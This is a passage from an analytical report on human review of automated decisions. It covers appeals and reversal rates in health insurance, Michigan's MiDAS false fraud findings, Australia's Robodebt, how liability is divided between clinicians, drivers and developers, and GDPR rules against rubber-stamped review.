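No published study appears to show whether any of these laws has reduced wrongful refusals. Arizona's has been in force only since July 2026. California's took effect earlier, but many insurers there already used clinicians to refuse care, so the law may have changed little in practice. A federal rule now requires Medicare Advantage and several other kinds of plan to publish yearly approval and refusal rates. Those rates could reveal a sudden rise in refusals, but they combine decisions by software with decisions by people and don't identify which refusals were wrong. To test a clinician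 rule, a regulator would need to know which requests the software flagged, how often clinicians disagreed with it, and how independent doctors judged a random sample of the same files.

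## Appeals, where the affected person has to call for the human

Laws that require a clinician to decide any refusal protect patients before the refusal letter is sent. After that, their main protection is an appeal, a human backup that they have to request themselves. An appeal can correct errors that the organisation doesn't know it made, but it relies on people who may be ill, out of work or unaware that a decision was made.

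### What an appeal needs

Suppose an insurer's software refuses to cover a patient's knee scan and sends him a letter. To appeal, he has to receive the letter, and it has to give a specific reason. He can work out which document to send if the reason is "no physiotherapy on record", but "not medically necessary" gives him nothing to answer. He also needs enough time to find the document and the means to send it and argue his case, which may include a lawyer or a phone line that somebody answers.

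Finally, the reviewer must be free to reach a different decision. If the nurse checks only whether the software applied the rules correctly to the file it had, she will uphold the refusal, because the software did apply them correctly.

Patients drop out at each step of an appeal, and the losses compound. If 90% of wrongly refused patients read the letter, 70% of those understand what went wrong, and half of those have the time and means to respond, only 31.5% of the wrongful refusals reach a reviewer. Even a reviewer who recognised every error would leave more than two-thirds of the wrongful refusals in place.

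Patients almost never appeal against wrongful approvals, so an insurer that learned about its software's errors only from appeals would hear about wrongful denials but might never suspect the wrongful approvals. Wrongful approvals are more likely to be discovered when someone else has a stake in the decision, such as an employer disputing a former worker's claim for unemployment benefit.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

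In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorisation requests, 7.7% of the total. According to KFF, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

Insurers reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed. Only 11.5% were appealed, so insurers reversed 9.3% of all refusals, or about 380,000 of the 4.1 million. Nobody looked again at the 88.5% that were not appealed, so the reversal rate does not show that four in five of all refusals were wrong. Let u be the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. If every reversal corrected an error and every refusal upheld on appeal was right, the share of all refusals that were wrong is 0.093 + 0.885u.

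| Share of unappealed refusals that were wrong (u) | Share of all refusals that were wrong | Number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 0.4 million |
| 10% | 18% | 0.7 million |
| 40% | 45% | 1.8 million |
| 80.7%, the same as among appeals | 80.7% | 3.3 million |

The figure in the last row is probably too high, since doctors have the most reason to appeal their strongest cases. The figure in the first row is almost certainly too low, because some patients with good cases give up. The share of refusals appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan to 19.9% at CVS Health, and the strength of the cases alone is unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors may be less inclined to appeal its decisions.

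New documents also make reversals an unreliable count of reviewers' errors. KFF notes that a reversal may mean the insurer should have approved the original request, or that the doctor had left out required paperwork. In the second case, the reviewer decided correctly on the file she had, though the patient still waited for care he was entitled to. If half of the 2024 reversals came from new documents, appeals would have revealed reviewers' errors in only 4.6% of refusals. The 90% figure alleged for nH Predict has the same problems.

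KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers figures for 2025, the first year for which insurers had to publish them on their own websites. The figures include two other markets, Medicaid plans run by private insurers and plans sold on the federal HealthCare.gov marketplace.

| Market, 2025 | Standard requests refused | Appealed refusals reversed |
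|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov marketplace | 18% | 43% |

KFF calculated its Medicare Advantage figures for 2024 and 2025 differently, so the much higher refusal rate and much lower reversal rate in 2025 are not directly comparable with those for 2024. The 2024 figures count every request, while those for 2025 cover only the largest insurers and leave urgent requests out of the reversal rates. Most importantly, insurers only had to publish percentages for 2025, so KFF weighted each company by its number of members instead of its number of requests or appeals.

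The choice of weighting matters because the companies that refuse most often tend to receive fewer requests. In 2024 UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and refused 12.8% of them, while Elevance received 3.0 per member and refused 4.2%. If the two had equal membership, their average refusal rate would be 8.5% weighted by members but 6.4% weighted by requests. The change from 2024 to 2025 therefore isn't good evidence that insurers became stricter.

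A higher reversal rate in one market also doesn't necessarily mean that its first decisions are worse. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, a step the other two markets don't have. KFF cites the US health department's inspector general, who suggested that plans facing outside review may look harder at their own refusals first. A higher reversal rate could therefore reflect better appeals. The markets also serve people with different medical needs, so their requests differ.

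To measure u, someone has to review decisions that nobody appealed. Insurers don't publish such reviews, but Michigan did one after its unemployment agency let software accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud.

### How MiDAS accused people

Michigan came out of the 2008 recession short of money. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and a state audit suggested it had missed millions of dollars in overpayments, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The agency hired private companies to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which began flagging people for fraud in October 2013. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the agency also laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud.

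MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers had reported, going back up to six years. Lawyers for the claimants say it treated the employer's account as true when the two differed. It also spread wages evenly over a quarter. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407 in early 2015 before losing his job at the start of February. MiDAS divided that amount by the 13 weeks of the quarter and got about $724 a week, so he appeared to have been working while he claimed benefits.

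After finding a discrepancy, the system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire to return within 10 days. One question, quoted in *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity*, was whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information to obtain benefits. According to the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the system's logic led to a finding of fraud if the claimant didn't return the form or chose certain answers. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the benefits. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, the agency began taking their wages and tax refunds.

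In most cases, no employee ever looked at the file. Claimants could reach a person only by appealing, and the appeals process failed them at nearly every step.

The questionnaires went to an online account that people had little reason to check once their benefits stopped. Undark reports that paper letters often went to old addresses. Teddy Broe had stopped using his online account and missed the agency's messages there. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency took his tax refunds in May 2015 and at first rejected his appeal as late. It later reconsidered and decided in his favour.

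Lillian Scott's case shows that a notice can be useless even when it arrives. In May 2014 the agency sent her six documents on one day, under four case numbers. The fraud notice said that her actions "indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information", but didn't say what those actions were. She didn't appeal in time, and the agency seized her tax refunds and part of her wages. In *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023), the Michigan Court of Appeals called the notice "plainly deficient" and gave her 30 days to seek a review of the fraud finding, nine years after the agency made it.

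People who understood the accusation still struggled to respond. State auditors found that the agency received more than 260,000 calls in one month of 2014 and left about 90% of them unanswered. Michigan didn't provide free lawyers for people accused of unemployment fraud until 2017. Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of his case only after the state had taken $11,000 from his tax refund. When he reached someone by phone, they told him he had missed the deadline. A judge eventually dismissed the charge, but by then he had declared bankruptcy and gone without some of his diabetes treatment.

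An appeal can succeed too late to prevent harm if the decision stays in force while the appeal is pending. Grant Bauserman protested on time against the agency's December 2014 demand for $19,910. The agency still took his tax refund the following June, and it didn't accept until September that he had been eligible all along. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

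The agency also had little financial reason to look for its own mistakes. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*.

### What the agency found when it looked again

The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and said that trained staff would decide every case. Under pressure from Congressman Sander Levin, it then began reviewing its earlier findings. The first review covered 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone, and 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. The Michigan Court of Appeals, quoting a federal court, attributes this review to the state's Auditor General, but Undark describes it as the agency's own partial audit.

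The final totals in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) cover only people who had not appealed.

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All unappealed cases | 62,784 | 70% |

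The final reversal rate for cases decided by computer alone was 85%, lower than the well-known 93%. If the 40,195 cases include the first 22,427, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the rest.

Only 4,955 other cases had gone through appeals, about 7% of the total. Even if all of them had been false accusations, appeals would have dealt with about one in ten of the roughly 49,000 fraud findings that didn't stand up. For these decisions u was about 70%, far too high to treat the lack of an appeal as agreement. This figure can't be applied to health insurance, where a doctor often appeals for the patient and a clinician is supposed to have made the refusal.

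The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Many may therefore still have owed the overpayment, but adding a fraud penalty was itself a serious error.

### Whether staff involvement helped

The error rate in the table is about half as high for cases that involved an investigator, but the two groups are not a controlled comparison, so the investigators may not have caused the difference. An interim report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives a similar rate for cases with some staff involvement, with 6,872 of 14,454 findings reversed (47.5%).

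MiDAS opened every case and passed only some to investigators, not at random, so the two groups probably differed from the start. The computer-only group, for example, would include people who never returned the questionnaire, and the agency had little evidence about them beyond the missing reply. "Some level of staff involvement" could also mean anything from a full inquiry to a single click. The agency also reviewed most of the two groups at different times, perhaps by different standards. Investigators may well have prevented some false accusations, but the figures can't show how many.

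According to the interim report, 72% of the reversals (about 4,950 of 6,872) occurred because the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. This was a common-cause failure, because the staff had worked from the same faulty figures as the software. Without those cases, the reversal rate would have been about 13%.

The agency normally reversed such a finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which was often hard to get. Some of these reversals therefore show only that the agency couldn't prove its case. Another 15% came from new information the agency got by contacting the claimant, and 7.5% from information that reached it after the original decision. Calling claimants before accusing them might have prevented many of these reversals.

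### Refunds and a settlement

The agency refunded about $20.8 million, and the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to the Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2017). State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) asked the public for help reaching about 500 people who still hadn't claimed their money.

A refund doesn't pay for a lost home or a bankruptcy, so Bauserman and others sued for damages. The state argued that they already had other remedies under its unemployment law. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three and held that people can claim damages from the state for a breach of their constitutional rights if no other adequate remedy exists. The state announced a $20 million settlement that October (State of Michigan, 2022), and the Court of Claims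 gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

Carr puts the number of people covered at about 3,000, although the state had wrongly accused about 40,000. The gap is partly due to another deadline, which required claimants to sue within six months of first losing money. Bauserman filed the case in September 2015, so people whose money the agency had first taken much before that spring were too late. Michigan Public (2022) reported the cut-off when the state announced the deal. Compensation therefore depended mostly on when people first lost money, and some who were hurt early in the scheme got none.

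### Checking food aid before payment

Michigan is now using AI in another benefit programme, with human review at a different stage. In March 2026 its health department told state senators that an AI tool was screening food-aid cases before any money went out, to find those most likely to contain a payment error. Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) quotes the department as saying that staff remain responsible for every decision. If staff do judge each flagged case, the arrangement is human-first and avoids MiDAS's worst feature.

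The incentive still favors refusing doubtful applications for food aid, because a caseworker who approves one may cost the state money. A new federal law makes states pay part of the cost of the aid according to their payment error rate, which doesn't count wrongful rejections. Applicants would have to appeal to correct wrongful refusals, but Jennifer Lord, who represented people in the Bauserman case, points out that some have no computer and can't meet tight deadlines.

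### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 the government compared the income that benefit recipients had declared each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match, it asked the recipient to explain. When people didn't answer, or couldn't produce payslips that might be several years old, the system spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from that. A student who worked only in the summer would appear to have earned money all year, including the months on benefits.

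Before Robodebt, government staff were expected to establish that a debt existed, getting records from employers if necessary, but under Robodebt the recipient had to prove that it didn't. Appeals became the ordinary way of finding out the facts instead of a safeguard, and anyone who failed to respond lost by default. MiDAS likewise treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud.

Some people who appealed won. In 2017 a member of Australia's administrative tribunal ruled in several cases that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government didn't challenge these rulings in court, but it kept using averaging for everyone else. An appeal corrects one decision, and unless the organisation also changes the rule behind it, the software will keep making the same error for people who don't appeal.

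The government conceded in a Federal Court case in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

### A right to complain to more than a machine

The EU's Digital Services Act lets online platforms use software to remove a post or suspend an account, but requires human involvement if the user appeals. The platform must normally give users its reasons and let them complain for free for at least six months. Under Article 20, it must decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and may not rely solely on automated means. Small companies are mostly exempt. These rules are separate from the rights over automated decisions in the GDPR, the EU's data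 protection law.

The Act addresses several of the failures in Michigan by requiring notice, reasons and a long period to respond. Its requirement for human review is weaker, because "under the supervision of" staff could describe a person who studies each post or one who oversees software that sorts thousands of complaints, so nominal review remains possible. The Act also gives people who report a post a right to complain if the platform leaves it up. Few other appeal systems let people challenge what amounts to a wrongful approval.

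The European Commission reports that EU users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. Users who are still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. The Commission says these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

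The 30% is well below the 80.7% for Medicare Advantage, but that doesn't mean platforms' software is more accurate than insurers' decisions. Complaining about a deleted post takes a few clicks, so people with weak cases are more likely to try, which lowers the reversal rate. The 52% comes from a tiny group of users who cared enough to complain twice. Users never complain about most of the billions of moderation decisions that platforms report to the Commission's public database each year. Some of those decisions concern spam, but others may be mistakes that the affected users didn't think were worth contesting.

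## Who is held responsible, and when the law counts a person as having decided

People who appeal against an automated decision want it corrected, and many also want to know who was to blame. An organisation with a human reviewer can blame the reviewer. It can argue, for example, that a nurse is responsible for the refusal of a scan because she could have approved it. By the same reasoning, a driver who could have braked is responsible for a crash.

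Philosophers since Aristotle have held that people deserve blame only for what they controlled and knew, or should have known, they were doing. By that standard, a reviewer is to blame for letting a machine's error stand only if she could have corrected it. She needed evidence of the error that she had or should have looked for, time to examine it, and the authority to change the decision. She also needed a real option, meaning another course she could take without unreasonable harm to herself. If naviHealth's staff did risk discipline for departing from the predicted length of stay, they had the authority to disagree but hardly a real option.

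A reviewer can be responsible even when one of the conditions for responsibility is missing. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, so they can't have known what was in the files. But they are responsible for signing files they knew they hadn't read, and Cigna is responsible for building a process that let them do it. Blaming the doctors more doesn't mean blaming the company less, but a court dividing damages has to decide how much each pays.

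### Two ways to be wrong about an alert

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), a BMJ analysis, describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the alert, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool is right.

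Suppose she overrides the alert and the nodule is cancer. She had the authority and time to order a biopsy. It is harder to say whether she had the knowledge, because she knew that the alert contradicted her judgment but perhaps not how often the tool's alerts are right. If nine in ten of its alerts on nodules like this one are false, overriding may have been reasonable on the evidence she had. Nobody can judge her fairly without that figure, and the hospital may never have given it to her.

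Now suppose she accepts the alert and the nodule is harmless. By the four conditions she is at least as responsible, because she had evidence against the alert and set it aside. She could have overridden the tool, but her hospital had chosen it, and the hospital and the courts had attached paperwork and legal risk to disagreeing with it.

The patient in the first case has an obvious reason to sue. The patient in the second may be relieved that the biopsy found nothing, and may never learn that the doctor thought it unnecessary. Fear of liability therefore gives doctors a reason to demand stronger evidence before they object to an alert, so they will correct fewer false alarms.

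### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Experiments with mock jurors suggest this fear is realistic. In a study described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, said that missing something AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

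Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later experiment by some of the same researchers. They gave 282 mock jurors a case in which AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care when she read it once, compared with 53% when she read it twice.

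The second reading made no difference to the patient, but jurors could reasonably take it as a sign of care because the radiologist had formed her own view and then reconsidered it. More than half still found against her. AJMC (2026) notes that the study can't predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

A hospital might adopt double reading to reduce its legal risk, but that wouldn't show that its readings had become more accurate. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who judged a case before seeing the AI's answer did no better than those who saw the answer first. Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong may be an easier way to get fairer verdicts. According to Penn State, jurors in earlier work were less inclined to hold the radiologist liable when they knew the error rates. Judging the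 endocrinologist also requires knowing the AI's error rates.

These experiments cover only doctors who wrongly reject an alert. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) also covers doctors who accept advice and see the patient harmed. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose condition worsened after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The sample included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, whereas American juries decide between experts hired by each side.

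| What the doctor did | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave an unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave an unusual dose against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

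US adults rated the doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI agreed with her, whichever dose she gave. The German groups also rated doctors higher when the AI agreed, though some of those differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who departed from both the AI and standard care.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. That seems right, but the same results also mean doctors have a legal reason not to override it. The differences are modest, and all the averages are above the midpoint of 4, so most participants probably didn't think any of these doctors was clearly unreasonable. Participants also answered alone, from a short written case, without hearing lawyers or discussing the case with each other.

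### Moral crumple zones

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails, but that this protects the technology's reputation rather than the person.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not directly display the water level the operators needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

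Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the organisation, but still wrote that without human failures the accident would have been "a minor incident". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. They had the authority to act but lacked the knowledge they needed because of the control room's design. The plant's managers had also tolerated clogged filters and told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

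The fatal Uber crash in Tempe fits the idea less neatly. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, though the company did settle with members of the victim's family. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been looking at her phone and deserved some of the blame, but investigators had also faulted Uber for doing too little to prevent such inattention.

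An operator can therefore be at fault and still take blame that belongs to others. Elish's concept helps identify those others, but it can't determine how much blame each of them deserves.

### When oversight rules protect the organisation

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that laws can create moral crumple zones, where people take the blame for failures of automated systems they had little control over. He examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He concludes that people can't reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight, and that requiring it makes flawed algorithms look acceptable. Agencies and their suppliers can then promote an algorithm as better than people, but point to the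 human reviewer when someone criticises it.

After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Green argues that the chief and the suppliers were more responsible, because they had chosen to use a system that the chief himself admitted was wrong 96% of the time. Such a system might still produce useful leads if detectives investigated each one properly, but the department chose to use it when it could expect that some of them would not.

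Green also criticises a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that may only confirm what a judge would have decided anyway. To improve sentencing, a score has to change some sentences, and then the judge's discretion doesn't resolve doubts about the score's accuracy.

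Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. He also says that if officials don't trust an algorithm without many human overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. That goes too far, since a system with a 2% error rate may be worth using with a reviewer who corrects some of the errors and adds few of her own. Green cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. But his demand for evidence doesn't depend on people always failing, since it only requires whoever relies on a human check to show that it works.

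Medical writers make the same complaint. Toro-Tobon and colleagues say that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs, which makes busy doctors the final guarantors of products they can't inspect. In a Lancet viewpoint summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026) in *Who's really in the loop?*, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that current rules treat responsibility as individual and obscure the part institutions play. They want liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and they want communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems.

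The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes an example from the law professor Nicholson Price that gives the best reason for shifting responsibility from the doctor to the organisation. An algorithm for detecting pneumonia worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise features of the hospital instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray cannot discover this, but a developer can by comparing results across hospitals. Responsibility requires knowledge, and when a fault appears only across many cases, the doctor lacks that knowledge while the organisation has it or could get it.

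### Why it can still help to name a person

Moving all responsibility to organisations would also have a drawback, because a company can pay damages but only a person can listen to an objection and be persuaded by it. A patient refused a scan may want compensation, but he probably first wants someone to hear him out, explain the refusal and change it if it was wrong. Brian Russell, the Michigan electrician accused of fraud, did reach a person, who only told him that he had missed the deadline. A named official who had his file and the power to reopen the case would have helped him far more.

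An official can answer for a decision without taking the blame for it. She need not have caused the error, and she may explain that the software or the rule was at fault, but she does need the authority to correct the error. If the organisation names someone without that authority, the person affected gains little and the employee becomes a target for that person's anger.

Liability may also make reviewers more careful, since researchers have found that automation bias depends partly on how accountable people are. After the sale, a developer can't stop a hospital from using a tool on unsuitable patients or giving a radiologist ten seconds per scan. Each party should therefore be liable for what it controls. A doctor should be liable for not reading a file she had time to read, her hospital for the time it allowed her, and the developer for defects in the software.

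According to The Regulatory Review, Price proposes that in the short term hospitals and regulators give clinicians who remain in the process clear and limited duties, with training and support. In the longer run, he wants regulators to test medical AI with as little help from clinicians as possible, and experts to audit random samples once it is in use.

### Immunity for the person in the driving seat

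Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* moves criminal responsibility away from a human backup. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", someone in a position to control a vehicle while an approved self-driving feature is driving it. If the car runs a red light while the feature is driving, the user-in-charge commits no offence.

She loses this immunity once the car has signalled her to take over and the transition period has ended, unless the offence results from the car breaching certain safety requirements. Under the Act, if something the car did earlier leads to an offence after she takes over, she is guilty only if her own driving fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

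The user-in-charge keeps her other duties. The immunity covers how the car drives, not her own condition, so it wouldn't excuse her for being drunk. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls or a badly parked car that she chooses to leave, and it doesn't protect someone who tampers with the car to use the feature where it isn't approved. In court, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time.

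These rules match the four conditions fairly closely. The user isn't responsible until the car has alerted her that she needs to act and given her time to do so. The weak point is the transition period, because a length that suits most drivers may be too short for the slowest.

Responsibility for how the car drives passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", the company behind the technology. Mondaq's *Driverless Trucks And Vans* explains that journeys with nobody able to take over also need a licensed operator to oversee them. Injured people can claim without first working out which of these companies was at fault. Under an earlier law from 2018, which Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* discusses, insurers compensate victims of accidents involving automated vehicles and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

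The immunity didn't take effect when Parliament passed the Act. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* reported in January 2026 that many of the Act's provisions were still not in force. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reported that in October 2026 the government was still working on the safety standard for self-driving cars, which Parliament must approve, and expected to consult on the remaining rules around the turn of the year.

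### Developers who accept liability for a diagnosis

Some medical software already works without a clinician's judgement. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result that no specialist has to interpret. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the software's performance when clinics use it as directed. The American Medical Association has said since 2019 that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses.

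This liability comes from contracts and professional policy, so a developer can often avoid it by selling its product as an aid to the doctor. That gives companies a commercial reason to keep requiring a doctor's signature even if her review no longer improves the results.

EU countries are due to apply a new product liability directive from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so people injured by defective AI can claim from its maker without proving negligence. It covers death, injury and property damage, but not the loss from a wrongly refused loan or benefit. People seeking compensation for that loss still have to rely on other laws.

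### A jury divides the fault in Florida

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so he was supposed to watch the road. He bent down to look for his phone, went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

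In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal accident involving Autopilot, the first verdict by a federal jury over such an accident (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee, the driver, had already settled with the victims.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, lists three features that the victims' lawyers said the car should have had: a restriction on using Autopilot on roads like the one where the crash happened, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The camera's purpose would have been to keep the human backup working. On the lawyers' theory, a company that relies on drivers to pay attention has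 to design for the likelihood that their attention will lapse.

The Chamber, a business lobby, answers that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that braking for objects beside the road would cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. It also warns that such verdicts punish companies for adding safety technology. The point about the accelerator is strong, because a driver who takes control of the speed is more than a backup. But the victims' side argues that McGee had been misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If Tesla misled him, it helped cause the inattention that it blames for the crash.

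Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit appeals court. On 9 November, Tesla was still urging that court to throw out the verdict, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026). The appeal was then undecided, so the division of fault may not last.

The jury still assigned the driver about two-thirds of the blame. Britain's new immunity wouldn't have protected him, because it covers only features that don't need a person to watch the road.

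### When a signature removes protection

Other laws focus more on whether a person made the decision than on who pays. The best known is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

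Giving people a right to human review only when a decision is "solely" automated encourages companies to add a reviewer in name only. Suppose a European lender's software refuses loans by itself. A rejected applicant can insist that a person look at his case. The lender then hires a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal without reading it, and claims that its decisions are no longer solely automated. The applicant gets the same refusal and may lose his right to a real review.

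Green cites European guidance that human involvement must be meaningful, not just a token gesture, and British guidance that rubber-stamping a decision doesn't take it outside Article 22. Courts can also examine what the human reviewer did. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber hadn't shown that its staff played more than a symbolic role in deactivating several drivers' accounts, so the court treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

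Some guidance also treats very frequent agreement with the machine as a sign that nobody is really deciding. It makes sense to investigate when agreement is that frequent, but setting reviewers a target for disagreement could do harm. Suppose the lender's software is wrong in 2% of cases and the clerk overrides 5% to look independent. Even if she catches every error, she will also overturn correct decisions in 3% of cases, so the error rate will rise from 2% to 3%.

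### A score can be a decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on another way around Article 22. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave only general information and said that the banks made the decisions.

If the court had accepted that SCHUFA hadn't decided anything, SCHUFA would have owed applicants no explanation, and the bank couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

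The judgment focuses on how much influence the machine had, so a bank employee's signature isn't enough to show that a person decided. By the same reasoning, a predicted length of stay that staff almost always follow might count as a decision in Europe. The court didn't say how strong the influence has to be, and a company that supplies scores may not know how closely its customers follow them.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Regulators already used this test to deal with rubber-stamping, and the Act makes it law. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, or using personal data to predict things about someone.

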